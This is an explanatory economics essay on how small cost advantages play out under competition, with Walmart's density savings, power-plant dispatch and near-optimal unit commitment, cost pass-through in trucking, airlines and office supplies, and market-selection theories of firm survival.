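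Walmart doesn't publish what it costs to supply each store, so Holmes (2011), in *The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and Economies of Density*, inferred the value of keeping stores close together from the company's choices. When Walmart opens a store near an existing one, the new store takes some of the old one's customers. If Walmart knowingly accepted those lost sales, the savings from having stores close together must have been worth at least as much.

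Holmes first built a model of how shoppers choose among the Walmarts within 25 miles of home, which let him estimate the lost sales. He then calculated how sales, wages and rents would have changed if pairs of stores had swapped opening dates, such as one that opened in 1962 and another in 1964. He assumed that the order Walmart chose was at least as profitable as any of these alternatives. If a swap would have raised sales but put stores further from their distribution centres, being close must have been worth at least the sales that Walmart gave up. Swaps with the opposite effects set an upper limit. By averaging over many swaps, he narrowed that value to a small range.

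The lecture slides *The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and the Economies of Density* give Holmes's result as a saving of about $3,500 a year for each mile that a store is closer to its distribution centre. Holmes puts the average sales of an ordinary Walmart at $47.0 million in 2005, so moving one 100 miles closer would save about 0.7% of its sales. A supercenter also sells groceries, which come from a second distribution centre. If both centres were 100 miles closer, the store would save $700,000 a year, or 0.8% of its average sales of $84.7 million.

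Trucking alone can't explain a figure as high as $3,500. If a store receives one delivery a day, each extra mile of distance adds 730 miles of round-trip driving a year. Even at the 2025 cost of $2.336 a mile, that comes to only about $1,700. Holmes attributes much of the remaining benefit to faster responses when demand changes. In the 2008 version of the paper, he gives the example of September 11, 2001, when Walmart restocked its shelves with American flags the same day. A planner that minimised only the trucking bill would have missed this benefit and probably chosen a less dense network.

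The estimate depends on Walmart having chosen its store locations well. If its managers packed stores too closely out of habit, the method would count their mistake as a saving. Holmes also treats distribution centre locations as given and leaves out competitors' store locations. He credits the whole benefit of density to distribution, although neighbouring stores may also be easier to manage and may advertise one another. The $3,500 is therefore better evidence of what a dense network was worth to Walmart than of what a logistics program could save.

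Shorter distances save Amazon money too. In *Amazon's economies of density*, Donnelly quotes a study that found Amazon saves between $0.17 and $0.47 on $30 worth of goods for every 100 miles it cuts from the shipping distance. That is 0.6% to 1.6% of the goods' value. A competitor with equally good routing software but more distant warehouses would still pay more for each delivery and would have to build new warehouses to catch up.

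## Power generation: how a small cost difference decides which plant runs

Wholesale electricity markets decide which plants run largely by ranking them on cost, so a power station whose costs are 1% above a rival's may sell nothing for hours at a time. A trucking firm with the same disadvantage will usually keep most of its customers.

In a typical American market, owners tell the grid operator how much electricity each plant can supply in every hour of the next day, and at what price. The operator accepts the cheapest offers first and moves up in price until it has enough to meet demand, a method called merit-order dispatch. The last offer it accepts sets the price for the hour, and every plant that runs receives that price, even if it offered to run for much less.

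An owner too small to move the price does best by offering power at short-run marginal cost, the extra cost of generating one more megawatt-hour, because a low offer doesn't reduce what the plant earns. This cost includes fuel, emissions costs and the part of operation and maintenance that varies with output, according to Monitoring Analytics (2025), the independent monitor of PJM, the largest regional power market in the US. Some owners bid badly for years, but the example below assumes everyone offers at marginal cost.

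A gas plant's marginal cost depends mainly on its heat rate, the amount of fuel energy it burns to generate one megawatt-hour. A plant that wasted no energy would need 3.41 million Btu (British thermal units), so a heat rate of 7.00 means the plant turns about 49% of its fuel into electricity. The spark spread is the price of a megawatt-hour minus the cost of the gas burned to make it. If electricity sells for $40 and gas costs $4 per million Btu, a plant with a heat rate of 7.00 has a spark spread of $12.

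### Two gas plants one percent apart

Suppose gas costs $4 and two gas plants, A and B, have heat rates of 7.00 and 7.07. Fuel then costs $28.00 per megawatt-hour at plant A and $28.28 at plant B. Both are in a small hypothetical market that also has 200 megawatts (MW) of wind, which burns no fuel, 300 MW of nuclear power with a marginal cost of $8, and an old gas plant with a heat rate of 10 and a fuel cost of $40. Each gas plant can supply 200 MW. The table shows what each plant earns per megawatt-hour after its marginal cost but before fixed costs such as staff and loan payments.

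| Demand | Price | Wind | Nuclear | Gas A | Gas B | Old gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 MW | $28.00 | $28.00 | $20.00 | $0 | idle | idle |
| 800 MW | $28.28 | $28.28 | $20.28 | $0.28 | $0 | idle |
| 1,000 MW | $40.00 | $40.00 | $32.00 | $12.00 | $11.72 | $0 |

When B sets the price, A earns 28 cents beyond its fuel cost and B earns nothing beyond its own. When demand falls to 650 MW, B does not run. If B then cut its fuel use by 1%, its cost would drop to just under $28.00 and it would run in A's place, but it would also set the price and so still only cover its fuel cost. Moving up the ranking gives a plant more running hours, but most of its profit comes from hours when a much more expensive plant sets the price.

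The ranking also depends on what each plant pays for gas. If A paid $4.05 because of where it connects to the pipeline, its fuel would cost $28.35 and it would fall behind B.

A 1% fuel saving would double what A earns in the middle row, from 28 to 56 cents, but would add only 2.3% in the bottom row. A nuclear plant that cut its marginal cost by 1% would save 8 cents on a margin of $20 or more, and a wind farm has no fuel to save. An efficient gas plant therefore has thin margins in the hours when it is close to setting the price, but the nuclear plant and the wind farm do not have thin margins in any of these hours.

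Fixed costs can make a plant's yearly profit thin even if it earns a lot in its best hours. Suppose B sets the price for 2,000 hours a year and the old gas plant sets it for 1,000. For each megawatt of capacity, A earns $12,560 over the year and B earns $11,720. If both have fixed costs of $12,000 per megawatt, A makes a profit of $560 and B loses $280, so the 1% difference in fuel use decides whether the plant covers its costs. Wind and nuclear plants often have very large fixed costs too, but a slightly better heat rate would do little for a nuclear plant that couldn't pay off its construction loans.

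### Higher prices in PJM

These margins can widen quickly. In PJM, which covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, the average energy price rose by 50.4% in 2025, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. Utility Dive put the total wholesale bill at $67 billion, up 54%, whereas E&E News' *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025* put it at $80.5 billion. The totals may differ because they include different charges.

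Part of the increase came from the capacity market, which pays plants for being available whether or not they run. Utility Dive reported that capacity made up about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, up from 6.5% the year before. The monitor estimated that existing and forecast data centre demand had added $23.1 billion to suppliers' revenue over three capacity auctions. In one of them, Utility Dive reported, that demand raised the total by 82% to $16.1 billion.

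Capacity payments make a plant's profit less sensitive to its heat rate. If A and B each received an extra $20,000 per megawatt, their yearly profits would be $20,560 and $19,720. B would earn about 4% less than A, whereas without the payment B loses money and A makes a profit.

Energy margins widened further in early 2026. PJM's market monitor calculates how much a hypothetical new plant would earn from selling energy, after its short-run costs. In the first quarter, these earnings were 144% higher than a year earlier for an efficient combined-cycle gas plant, 213% for a simpler gas turbine, 199% for a coal plant and 64% for a nuclear plant, according to the monitor's release *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive*. Average demand grew by only 3.1%, but generation from oil, an expensive fuel, rose by 43.2%, so plants with higher running costs were probably setting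 the price more often.

Nuclear plants gained the least in percentage terms because they started with the widest margins. In the invented market, a price rise from $40 to $60 with no change in fuel costs would raise the nuclear plant's margin by 63% and A's by 167%. Both would gain $20 per megawatt-hour.

The monitor judged PJM's energy market competitive in 2025 but not its capacity auctions, partly because of forecast data-centre demand. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, called the price effects "very large" and said they "are not reversible", E&E News reported. New power stations could eventually reduce prices, but for now a typical PJM generator is probably under less pressure than a truckload carrier to improve its efficiency by another 1%.

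### Schedules with almost the same cost

Operators can't simply accept the cheapest offers in order, because many plants are expensive to start, cannot run below a minimum output and must stay on for several hours once started. A plant with cheap fuel may therefore be a poor choice for a peak that lasts one hour. Deciding which plants to start, and when, is called the unit commitment problem. Operators have only a few hours to solve it each day, so in large markets they often accept a small optimality gap (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018, *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*).

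A company that owns every plant has little reason to care which of two equally cheap schedules it uses. The Californian utility PG&E estimated that the program it used to schedule its own plants brought benefits of $15 million a year, according to *Positioning for a Competitive Electric Industry with PG&E's Hydro-Thermal Optimization Model*. In *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997) adapted a method based on this program to simulate an auction among separately owned plants. In the simulation, schedule changes that barely affected total cost significantly affected individual plants' profits. This volatility most affected the plants that often set the price.

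The same researchers reached a similar result in *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (1997), using PG&E's demand data and a stylized set of 17 plants. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren repeated the exercise in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (2008), using 276 generating units and the actual offers their owners had sent to New England's grid operator.

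Sioshansi and colleagues found the cheapest schedule for a day, which cost $8.07 million in a simplified model. They then used an older technique, Lagrangian relaxation, to produce eleven other schedules. This technique sets a trial price for electricity in each hour, calculates how each plant would run at those prices, and adjusts the prices until supply roughly matches demand. The eleven schedules cost between 0.5% and 1.8% more than the cheapest one, but each changed the earnings of at least 109 of the 276 units. The table shows the four units they reported in detail.

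| Unit | Daily profit, best schedule | Average over the eleven others | Range over the eleven others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 (idle) | −$7,458 | −$13,716 to $0 |
| 3 | −$2,387 | $479 | −$765 to $673 |
| 4 | −$18,499 | $152 | −$1,183 to $4,187 |
| 5 | $0 (idle) | −$12,564 | −$19,511 to −$2,642 |

These profits assume that owners offered their true costs. They also leave out make-whole payments, which most operators use to make up the difference when energy prices don't cover a plant's offered costs for the day. With these payments, units 1 and 5 would break even whether they ran or not. But even with them, earnings were higher or lower than in the best schedule by an average of about $850 to $1,200 per unit, and by more than $23,000 for the most affected unit in each schedule.

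Customers also paid more. On average, the eleven schedules cost about $102,000 more to carry out than the best one, but they raised payments to generators by about $360,000, or 2.1%. The $258,000 difference went from customers to plant owners. One cause was that all eleven schedules produced a price more than $45 too high in the same evening hour.

Modern optimizers get much closer to the best schedule, but the problem remains. In a fuller model of the New England market, the software passed through 38 near-best schedules before it found the best. One of them fell only $111 short of the maximum total benefit of $10.87 million, yet its prices were 1.35% higher on average. Individual units' profits changed by an average of 26 cents per megawatt-hour, even with make-whole payments. That is almost as much as the 28 cents plant A gained from its better heat rate, but A keeps its advantage every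 day, while a change of schedule may help a plant one day and hurt it the next.

These changes in profit did not shrink steadily as schedules got closer to the best one. A schedule with a gap of 0.13% changed profits by an average of 4 cents per megawatt-hour, while each of the next four, all closer to the best, changed them by 17 to 20 cents.

### Picking a schedule at random

A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring plans in a trusted range, would make this kind of variation deliberate. If a grid operator drew only from schedules within 0.1% of the lowest cost, generating costs could rise by at most 0.1%. Individual plant owners could gain or lose far more. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, by Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, includes an example of how this can happen even when the schedules cost exactly the same.

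Five identical plants can each produce either 25 MW or nothing, at a cost of $15 per megawatt-hour. Five cheaper plants are already running at full capacity, and the remaining demand is slightly more than four of the identical plants can supply. A more expensive, flexible plant supplies the difference and sets the price at $25 per megawatt-hour. Each of the four identical plants that run earns $250 an hour above its generating cost, and the fifth earns nothing. The operator could leave out any one of the five identical plants without changing the total cost.

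Choosing the schedule at random might be fairest here. If the same hour occurred once a day and the operator drew a new schedule each time, each plant would run on an average of 292 days a year, and usually between 277 and 307. A fixed rule for breaking ties could leave the same plant idle every day. But random selection would not average out mistakes that all the candidate schedules share, such as the overpriced evening hour in New England.

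The profits in this example also depend on how the operator calculates prices. Under the standard method, the operator fixes the schedule first and derives prices from it. Alternatively, the operator can calculate prices as if plants could be partly on, regardless of which ones it has chosen. The price in the example then falls to $15, and the identical plants make no profit whether they run or not, so their owners have no reason to mind if their plants are left out.

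Eldridge and colleagues tested both pricing methods on near-best schedules for two larger systems. They added up the changes in every generator's profit and in customers' benefit, so a dollar that moves from one plant to another counts twice. On a standard test system with 96 generators, the total averaged 10.1% of generating costs under the usual method and 0.12% under the alternative. On cases with about 1,000 generators, based on PJM's market in 2009, it averaged 0.80% and 0.01%. The largest changes fell on a small group of generators. An operator that wanted to randomize could avoid most of the redistribution by changing its pricing method, although the researchers caution that a good market design must also meet other aims.

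Without such a change, owners might try to avoid the lottery by committing their own plants to run instead of leaving the decision to the operator, which markets already allow. Such plants made up about 41% of offers in PJM and 78% of committed resources in the neighbouring Midwestern market, according to figures in the 2018 paper by Eldridge and colleagues. Many of these owners may just be working around poor modelling of their plants. But in the example with five identical plants, strategic behaviour under the standard pricing method would raise the expected cost by 1.4%, far more than a 0.1% tolerance would. An owner could also complain that the operator's choice was arbitrary and had cost it money, though nobody had made that argument in legal proceedings when the paper appeared.

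The tolerance applies to the system's total cost, not to each plant's. One percent of New England's $8.07 million is about $81,000 a day. Running a 200 MW plant like B instead of one like A for a whole day adds only $1,344, so a 1% tolerance leaves room for about 60 such swaps. A plant that had invested in a 1% better heat rate could lose much of its running time even if the operator stayed within the limit.

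### What competition did to generating costs

For most of the twentieth century, American regulators set a utility's prices to cover its costs, so saving money on staff or materials at a plant did little for the owner's profit. In the 1990s, some states began restructuring their electricity industries so that plants would earn market prices instead. In *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram (2007) used this change to test whether competition makes plants more efficient.

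The study covered fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999. It estimated how much labour, fuel and other inputs plants used for their level of output, then compared investor-owned plants in restructuring states with investor-owned plants elsewhere and with publicly owned plants, which the reforms hardly touched. Investor-owned plants in restructuring states improved most, and publicly owned plants improved least. According to Giberson's *Benefits Of Restructuring The Electric Industry In The Us*, an earlier version of the study estimated that the most improved group had cut its labour and non-fuel operating expenses by about 5%. The data end just as many of the new markets were opening, so these plants made the cuts in anticipation of competition.

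A 5% cut in these non-fuel expenses reduces total running costs by much less, because fuel is usually the largest expense at a fossil-fuel plant. If fuel were three-quarters of running costs, the saving would be 1.25% of the total. Still, a plant only 1.25% more expensive than its neighbour would rank below it whenever its offer included those costs. Such cost cutting also raises the question of whether safety suffers, especially at nuclear plants that utilities sold to new owners.

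Fabrizio and colleagues studied how efficiently each plant ran, while Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, studied whether the cheapest available plants were the ones running. Before market dispatch, local operators mostly dispatched the plants in their own areas and arranged trades with their neighbours. Areas switched to market dispatch at different times between 1999 and 2012. Cicala combined hourly data on demand with the costs, capacity and output of individual generators, and compared cost changes in areas that switched with those over the same period in areas that had not.

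Cicala found that markets reduced production costs by 5%. Areas traded 25% more electricity with one another, which raised the gains from trade by 55%, and the extra cost of running expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle fell by 16%. In a 2017 version of the paper, he valued the total saving at $3 billion a year but estimated that the gains from trade rose by only 20%, so the size of that increase is less certain.

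Markets also gave owners a reason to withhold a cheap plant when demand is high, which raises the price their other plants receive and forces more expensive plants to run. Cicala's method subtracts the extra generating cost of this withholding from the savings, so the 5% is a net figure. As Cicala acknowledges, it is an average across markets with different rules and areas that had previously dispatched plants differently, so a particular market may have saved much more or much less.

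The average saving of 5% from the switch to markets is large compared with the gap that a modern scheduling program leaves. An operator that accepted schedules up to 0.1% worse than the best would give up at most about a fiftieth of that saving, while one that accepted schedules up to 1% worse could give up a fifth. The operator has no rival that could take its business by scheduling plants slightly better, so it could probably afford the 0.1% loss. By contrast, a plant owner that let its fuel costs rise by 1% would still have to compete with every other plant in the ranking.

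## Who keeps the saving when rivals respond

A 1% cut in all costs raised the hypothetical trucking firm's operating profit by 24%, assuming the firm kept selling the same amount at the same price. In practice, a firm with lower costs may cut its price to win customers, and its rivals may cut theirs or find the same saving. How much of the saving the firm keeps depends on how its rivals respond and how readily customers switch.

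Pass-through is the share of a cost change that reaches the customer's price. If a carrier saves $1 on a trip and charges $0.40 less, pass-through is 40%. Firm-specific pass-through measures how a firm's price responds when only its own costs change, while industry-wide pass-through measures the response when every firm's costs change together. The two can be very different, even for the same firm.

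### Identical products and price competition

Suppose two carriers offer the same service, either could haul every load, and customers always choose the cheaper one. A load costs each carrier $90. If one charged $95, the other could take all the business by charging $94, so they undercut each other until both charge $90 and neither makes a profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

Now one carrier's unit cost falls by 1%, to $89.10. It can charge just under $90, take every load and earn about $0.90 on each. Its margin is only 1%, but its rival loses all its business. Customers gain almost nothing until the rival makes the same saving. Undercutting then pushes both carriers' prices down to $89.10, and customers get the whole saving. In this market, firm-specific pass-through is zero and industry-wide pass-through is 100%.

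Two similar power stations in a wholesale electricity market compete roughly this way, but most firms don't. A real carrier has a limited number of trucks, so it can't take every load, and its rival can still carry the rest.

### Two firms that choose how much to sell

In another standard model, called Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. The model suits firms that commit to capacity in advance, as airlines do when they plan their schedules.

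Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus the total output of two firms, A and B, and each unit costs either firm $90. When a firm sells one more unit, it earns its margin on that unit but lowers the price of everything else it sells by $1, so it stops expanding when its margin per unit, in dollars, equals the number of units it sells. If each firm sells q units, then 100 − 2q − 90 = q, so q is 3.33. The price is $93.33 and the operating margin is 3.6%. The table shows what happens when one or both firms cut their unit cost by 1%, to $89.10.

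| | Price | A's output | A's profit | B's output | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither saves | $93.33 | 3.33 | $11.11 | 3.33 | $11.11 |
| Only A saves | $93.03 | 3.93 | $15.47 | 3.03 | $9.20 |
| Both save | $92.73 | 3.63 | $13.20 | 3.63 | $13.20 |

If only A makes the saving, its profit rises by 39%, compared with the 27% that the fixed-price formula gives at a 3.6% margin. The rise is larger because A's extra output lowers the price by 30 cents, which shrinks B's margin, and B responds by selling less. B's profit falls by 17% and its market share drops from 50% to 43.5%, although its costs haven't changed.

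If both firms save, the price falls by 60 cents, so each gains 19%, less than the formula predicts. Firm-specific pass-through in this market is 33%, and industry-wide pass-through is 67%.

Even the 19% is probably too high for most industries. It depends on customers buying 9% more when the price falls by 0.6%, and a slightly lower trucking price doesn't give shippers 9% more freight to send.

### From an advantage to a penalty

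A more realistic market might have 28 equal firms and customers who together spend the same total amount whatever the price. If unit costs are again $90, Cournot competition produces the same $93.33 price and the same 3.6% margin. But a 1% saving has quite different effects. The table shows how a firm's profit changes from its level before anyone made the saving.

| | Two firms | 28 firms |
|---|---|---|
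| It is the only firm to save | +39% | +59% |
| Every firm saves | +19% | 0% |
| Every firm except this one saves | −17% | −46% |

The first of the 28 firms to make the saving raises its profit by 59%, since it can expand while barely affecting the price. As other firms follow, the price falls. Once all 28 have made the saving, the price is 1% lower, every firm's profit is back where it started, and customers have received the whole benefit.

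A firm that never makes the saving loses 46% of its profit, because it has to sell at the lower price with its old costs. It still makes money, so it won't necessarily go out of business. An early buyer gets the software to gain an advantage over its rivals, but once they have it too, the remaining firms buy it only to avoid the loss those purchases cause. If a vendor sells the same optimizer to everyone, no firm has an advantage over the others, but any firm that went without it would still lose profit.

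If one firm limited its planner in a way that raised its costs by 1%, and its 27 rivals did not, its profits would fall. If all 28 firms accepted the same limit, their profits would not change, and customers would pay about 1% more.

The vendor may take some of the saving too. Suppose it charges each of the two firms in the smaller market $3 for software that cuts unit costs by 1%. Firm A buys it because its profit would rise by $4.36 before the fee. Firm B then buys it because its profit before the fee would be $13.20 with the software and $9.20 without it. After the fee, each firm earns $10.20, which is less than the $11.11 it earned when neither had the software. Neither firm would gain by giving up the software alone, because its profit would fall to $9.20.

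### Thin margins when customers are loyal

An airline can have a thin margin even if its passengers are reluctant to switch. Suppose two airlines share 100 passengers on a route. Some passengers prefer the first airline's timetable, seats or frequent-flyer scheme, and others prefer the second's. The passenger with the strongest preference for each airline would pay up to $30 extra to fly with it, and the other passengers' preferences are spread evenly between these two extremes.

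If each passenger costs $90 to carry, both airlines do best by charging $120. A lower fare would win too few passengers to make up for earning less on the others. Each airline earns $30 per passenger on 50 passengers, or $1,500 in total. If aircraft, gates and offices cost it $1,285 no matter how many passengers it carries, its operating profit is $215, or 3.6% of revenue.

Easy entry can keep profit this low. If the route earned much more, another airline could start flying it, and airlines would keep entering until each barely covered its fixed costs. Passengers would still have strong preferences, and each airline would still earn a good margin on every ticket before fixed costs.

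In another market, two airlines have no fixed costs and offer almost the same service, so even the keenest passenger would pay only $3.33 extra for their preferred airline. Competition brings fares down to $93.33, which gives the same 3.6% operating margin. In each market, one airline then cuts its cost per passenger by 1%.

| | Close substitutes | Loyal customers, high fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
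| Fare before the saving | $93.33 | $120.00 |
| Operating margin before the saving | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Cheaper airline's market share | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| Change in its profit | +19% | +14% |
| Change in its rival's profit | −17% | −14% |

The saving matters for profit in both markets, but it moves many customers only when the airlines are close substitutes. In the second market, an airline with 1% lower costs wins half a passenger in every hundred. The 3.6% margin alone isn't enough to tell which kind of market it is, or how many customers a slightly more expensive airline would lose.

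The number of passengers is fixed in both markets, so if both airlines make the saving, fares fall by the full 90 cents and profits return to their original level. Loyal customers slow the loss of market share but don't let the airlines keep a saving they all make.

Airport slots, which are permissions to take off or land at a particular time at a busy airport, can change that. An airline with lower costs can't add flights without more slots, so its rivals keep their passengers. If no airline can add seats, airlines also have little reason to cut fares when costs fall for all of them. The British government's *Cost Pass Through Report* gives the more general result that, in a competitive market, customers receive less of an industry-wide cost change when firms can't easily change how much they supply.

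A shortage of new aircraft similarly limits supply. IATA counted 18,100 undelivered orders in May 2026, more than half the number of aircraft in service. So for now, airlines may keep more of a shared saving than they would if they could expand freely. Trucking firms will probably keep less, because buying a truck and hiring a driver is fairly easy.

### Staples and Office Depot

The US Federal Trade Commission had to distinguish the two kinds of pass-through when it tried to stop the office-supply chain Staples from merging with Office Depot. The companies argued that the merger would reduce their costs and that they would pass about two-thirds of the savings on to customers. Firm-specific pass-through was the relevant measure because a merger lowers the merging firms' costs but not their rivals'.

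*Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate* (Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues, 1998) estimated how much of a change in one firm's costs reaches its prices when its rivals' costs stay the same. It used monthly prices and costs for 30 products at about 500 Staples stores in 1995 and 1996. More expensive plastic raises the cost of pens for both Staples and a rival chain, while a good deal negotiated by a Staples manager lowers costs only for Staples. The researchers separated these effects by using both chains' costs to explain Staples's prices.

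In an estimate that left out Office Depot's costs, a 10% fall in Staples's costs went with a 5.7% fall in its prices, close to what the companies had claimed. But that figure mixes cost changes specific to Staples with those Office Depot shared. With Office Depot's costs included, Staples's prices fell by only 1.5% when it alone saved 10%, a firm-specific pass-through rate of 15%. They fell by about 8.5% when both chains saved 10%, an industry-wide rate of about 85%.

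These rates compare the percentage change in price with the percentage change in cost, so they differ a little from the dollar-for-dollar rates in the worked examples. If a product costs Staples $75 and sells for $100, a 1% saving is worth 75 cents. Staples would lower its price by 15 cents if it alone made the saving, and by 85 cents if its rivals made it too. In dollar terms, pass-through would be 20% in the first case and slightly more than 100% in the second.

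The court relied on the 15% figure when it temporarily blocked the merger. The companies objected that 17 of the 30 products sampled were pens, which made up only 2.3% of Staples's sales. That criticism is fair, although a second set of products, which the companies' own expert had matched for another purpose, gave nearly identical results. The researchers weren't neutral either, since Ashenfelter testified for the FTC and two of his co-authors worked there. The estimate also concerns the wholesale cost of goods, and a retailer might respond differently to a saving on deliveries.

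Still, the gap between 15% and 85% is very wide, and it is in the direction the models predict. Staples would probably have kept most of the saving if it had been the only chain with a better planner, but most of the benefit would have gone to customers if Office Depot had also bought the planner.

### Airline fuel

Cheaper jet fuel lowers costs for every airline, although not by the same amount per passenger. If every airline bought the same flight-planning software and cut its fuel use by 1%, this would affect costs in much the same way as a 1% fall in the price of fuel. Evidence on how fares respond to fuel prices is therefore a good guide to how they would respond to the software.

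Genakos, Grey and Ritz (2020), in *Generalized Linear Competition*, compared average ticket prices with fuel costs per passenger on US domestic routes from 2004 to 2013. Their data covered direct flights on 1,334 combinations of airline and route. High fares can leave seats empty, which raises the fuel cost per passenger. To avoid mistaking this for the effect of fuel costs on fares, they used only the part of fuel costs that they could predict from the market price of jet fuel.

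They found that the four large legacy carriers, which already flew between states before deregulation in 1978, raised fares by 66 cents for each extra dollar of fuel cost per passenger. Southwest, the largest low-cost airline, raised them by $1.42. It could do this partly because its planes used less fuel per passenger. When fuel prices rose, its rivals' costs rose more than its own, so they raised their fares too, and Southwest could raise its fares without losing many passengers.

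Differences in fuel efficiency explain about 23% of the gap between the two rates, and differences in routes explain about 39%. On routes that both served, the rates were 52% for the legacy carriers and 98% for Southwest. Genakos and colleagues attribute the remaining 38% of the gap mainly to differences in what the airlines offered passengers. Loyal customers have this effect in the invented airline example.

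Their model also connects pass-through to profit. Suppose a small cost change affects the whole industry, and the firm's sales rise or fall in proportion to its margin per unit. The change in its profit is then approximately

2 × (1 − pass-through) × the firm's direct saving

The direct saving is what the firm would gain if prices and sales stayed the same. Pass-through is the share of the saving that goes to customers as lower prices, and the rest stays in the firm's margin. The formula doubles this remainder because a wider margin also leads the firm to sell more. In the two-firm Cournot market, the direct saving was $3.00 and pass-through was two-thirds, so the formula gives 2 × 1/3 × $3.00 = $2.00. The exact answer was $2.09.

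For a legacy carrier with 66% pass-through, a shared fuel saving of $1 would add about 68 cents to profit, much more than we would expect from the 28-firm market. Southwest, with 142% pass-through, would lose 84 cents for every dollar it saved on fuel, because its fares would fall by more than its costs. An airline can therefore be worse off after every airline buys a program that works, but it would be even worse off if it were the only one without the program.

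These estimates come from a period when Southwest was unusual, and they leave out most low-cost airlines. We also can't tell from them what would happen if only one airline had the software. Koopmans and Lieshout (2016) note that, in theory, how much of a cost change airlines pass on to passengers depends strongly on whether it affects one firm or the whole sector.

Pass-through also takes time, as the fuel shock of 2026 has shown. In the second quarter, Delta recovered about 60% of its additional fuel costs from customers and United recovered roughly half, according to EMARKETER's *United, Delta show pricing power in premium travel*. Delta expected to recover close to 100% in the third quarter.

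Delta's third-quarter results are consistent with that. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta stays profitable, but rising fuel costs take a toll*, its adjusted fuel bill rose by 62%, or about $1.6 billion, from a year earlier. Its adjusted revenue rose by 16% to $17.6 billion, while its operating margin fell from 11.1% to 9.4%. Those margins imply an operating profit of about $1.7 billion in both years. When a company passes on a cost increase in full, its profit stays the same in dollars but becomes a smaller percentage of its revenue. But some of Delta's revenue growth may have come from strong demand, and its other costs also rose.

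American and Southwest paid similar fuel prices in the third quarter, $3.85 and $3.92 a gallon, but American lost $269 million while Southwest made $270 million, according to Global Times' *High fuel costs squeeze major US airlines' profits despite strong revenues* (2026). IATA had expected low-cost airlines in North America to cope less well than the big network airlines, because most have no premium cabins to sell. Southwest did better than that partly by charging new fees, as Skift (2026) reported for the second quarter, so its recovery doesn't isolate the effect of fuel costs on fares.

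When costs rise faster than airlines can raise fares, the airlines bear most of the increase at first. In 2008, jet fuel prices rose about 40% and the industry's operating margin fell from about 4% to around zero, according to ATC News' *Sudden Change is More Challenging Than High Fuel Prices*.

Fares may be even slower to fall than to rise. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, told investors in July 2026 that there had been "no fare decreases when fuel went down", Fortune (2026) reported. The dip in fuel prices was short and came during a year of strong demand, so fares might well have fallen if the dip had lasted. But if airlines can hold fares for a few months after their costs drop, they will keep a shared saving for that long, and an airline without the saving won't incur the penalty until fares fall.

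## Whether competition removes firms that are slightly less efficient

In the invented market with 28 firms, the firm that never made the 1% saving lost 46% of its profit but still made money. Many economists would expect it to disappear eventually, because more efficient rivals can undercut it and use their higher profits to expand. If those economists are right, a firm with a thin margin can't run a deliberately weak planner for long unless its rivals do the same.

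### The selection argument

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compared competition to natural selection. He thought firms know too little about the future to maximize profit, even if they want to. But firms that lose money disappear, whatever their owners intended, so the survivors may look as if they planned well. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, although none of the drivers knew about the stations.

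Alchian's condition for survival is fairly weak. A firm needs to make a profit, but not the highest possible profit, and it has to do well only relative to its actual competitors, even if they are all inefficient. The least efficient of the 28 firms meets this condition.

Luck also affects which firms survive. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm that has lasted for decades may also have been lucky, so its age alone is weak evidence of how well it plans.

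In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that a firm that happens to behave like a rational profit maximizer "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand" (quoted in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner, 1999). Other firms, he argued, lose resources and need outside money to keep going. He concluded that economists could reasonably assume that firms maximize profit, even if no manager ever calculates how to do so.

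The economist Sidney Winter objected that selection also needs a way to preserve and copy whatever works. If a firm's costs are low by accident, its rivals can't learn from it, and the firm may not know what to repeat. Winter also thought selection would be weak wherever competition was weak. He and Richard Nelson later described a case that suits Friedman's argument well. Prices are fixed, every firm can use the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. Under these conditions, the profit maximizers grow fastest and eventually dominate.

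Planning software fits Winter's requirement better than most business practices do, because a vendor can sell the same program to every carrier, while a gifted dispatcher's judgement is hard to copy.

Even so, selection through growth can take decades. The trucking firm in the earlier example earned $4 million on $25 million of capital, a return of 16%. An otherwise identical firm with 1% higher costs would earn $3.04 million, or 12.2%. If both reinvested all their operating profit and kept earning the same returns, the more efficient firm would be 40% larger than the other after ten years and would need about 21 years to reach twice its size. Interest, tax and dividends would slow this process.

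### Profit maximizers that go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner questioned whether profit maximizers would survive. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around an average and are added to its capital. The owner can pay out part of that capital at any time, and the firm fails if its capital reaches zero. Maximizing profit means maximizing the expected value of all the payouts, with later ones counting for less.

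As the firm grows, it has fewer good uses for extra capital, so beyond a certain level an extra dollar is worth more to the owners than to the firm. A profit maximizer therefore pays out everything above that level. Dutta and Radner prove that such a firm is almost certain to fail in finite time, because its cushion against losses stops growing and a long enough run of bad luck will eventually use it up. But a firm that pays out less than it earns on average can keep building its cushion, so it has some chance of surviving forever.

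Investors would rather fund a firm that maximizes profit, but a firm with an unusually good project can pay them the going rate of return without doing so. If new firms' behavior varies enough, nearly all the firms that survive after a long time will be ones that did not maximize profit.

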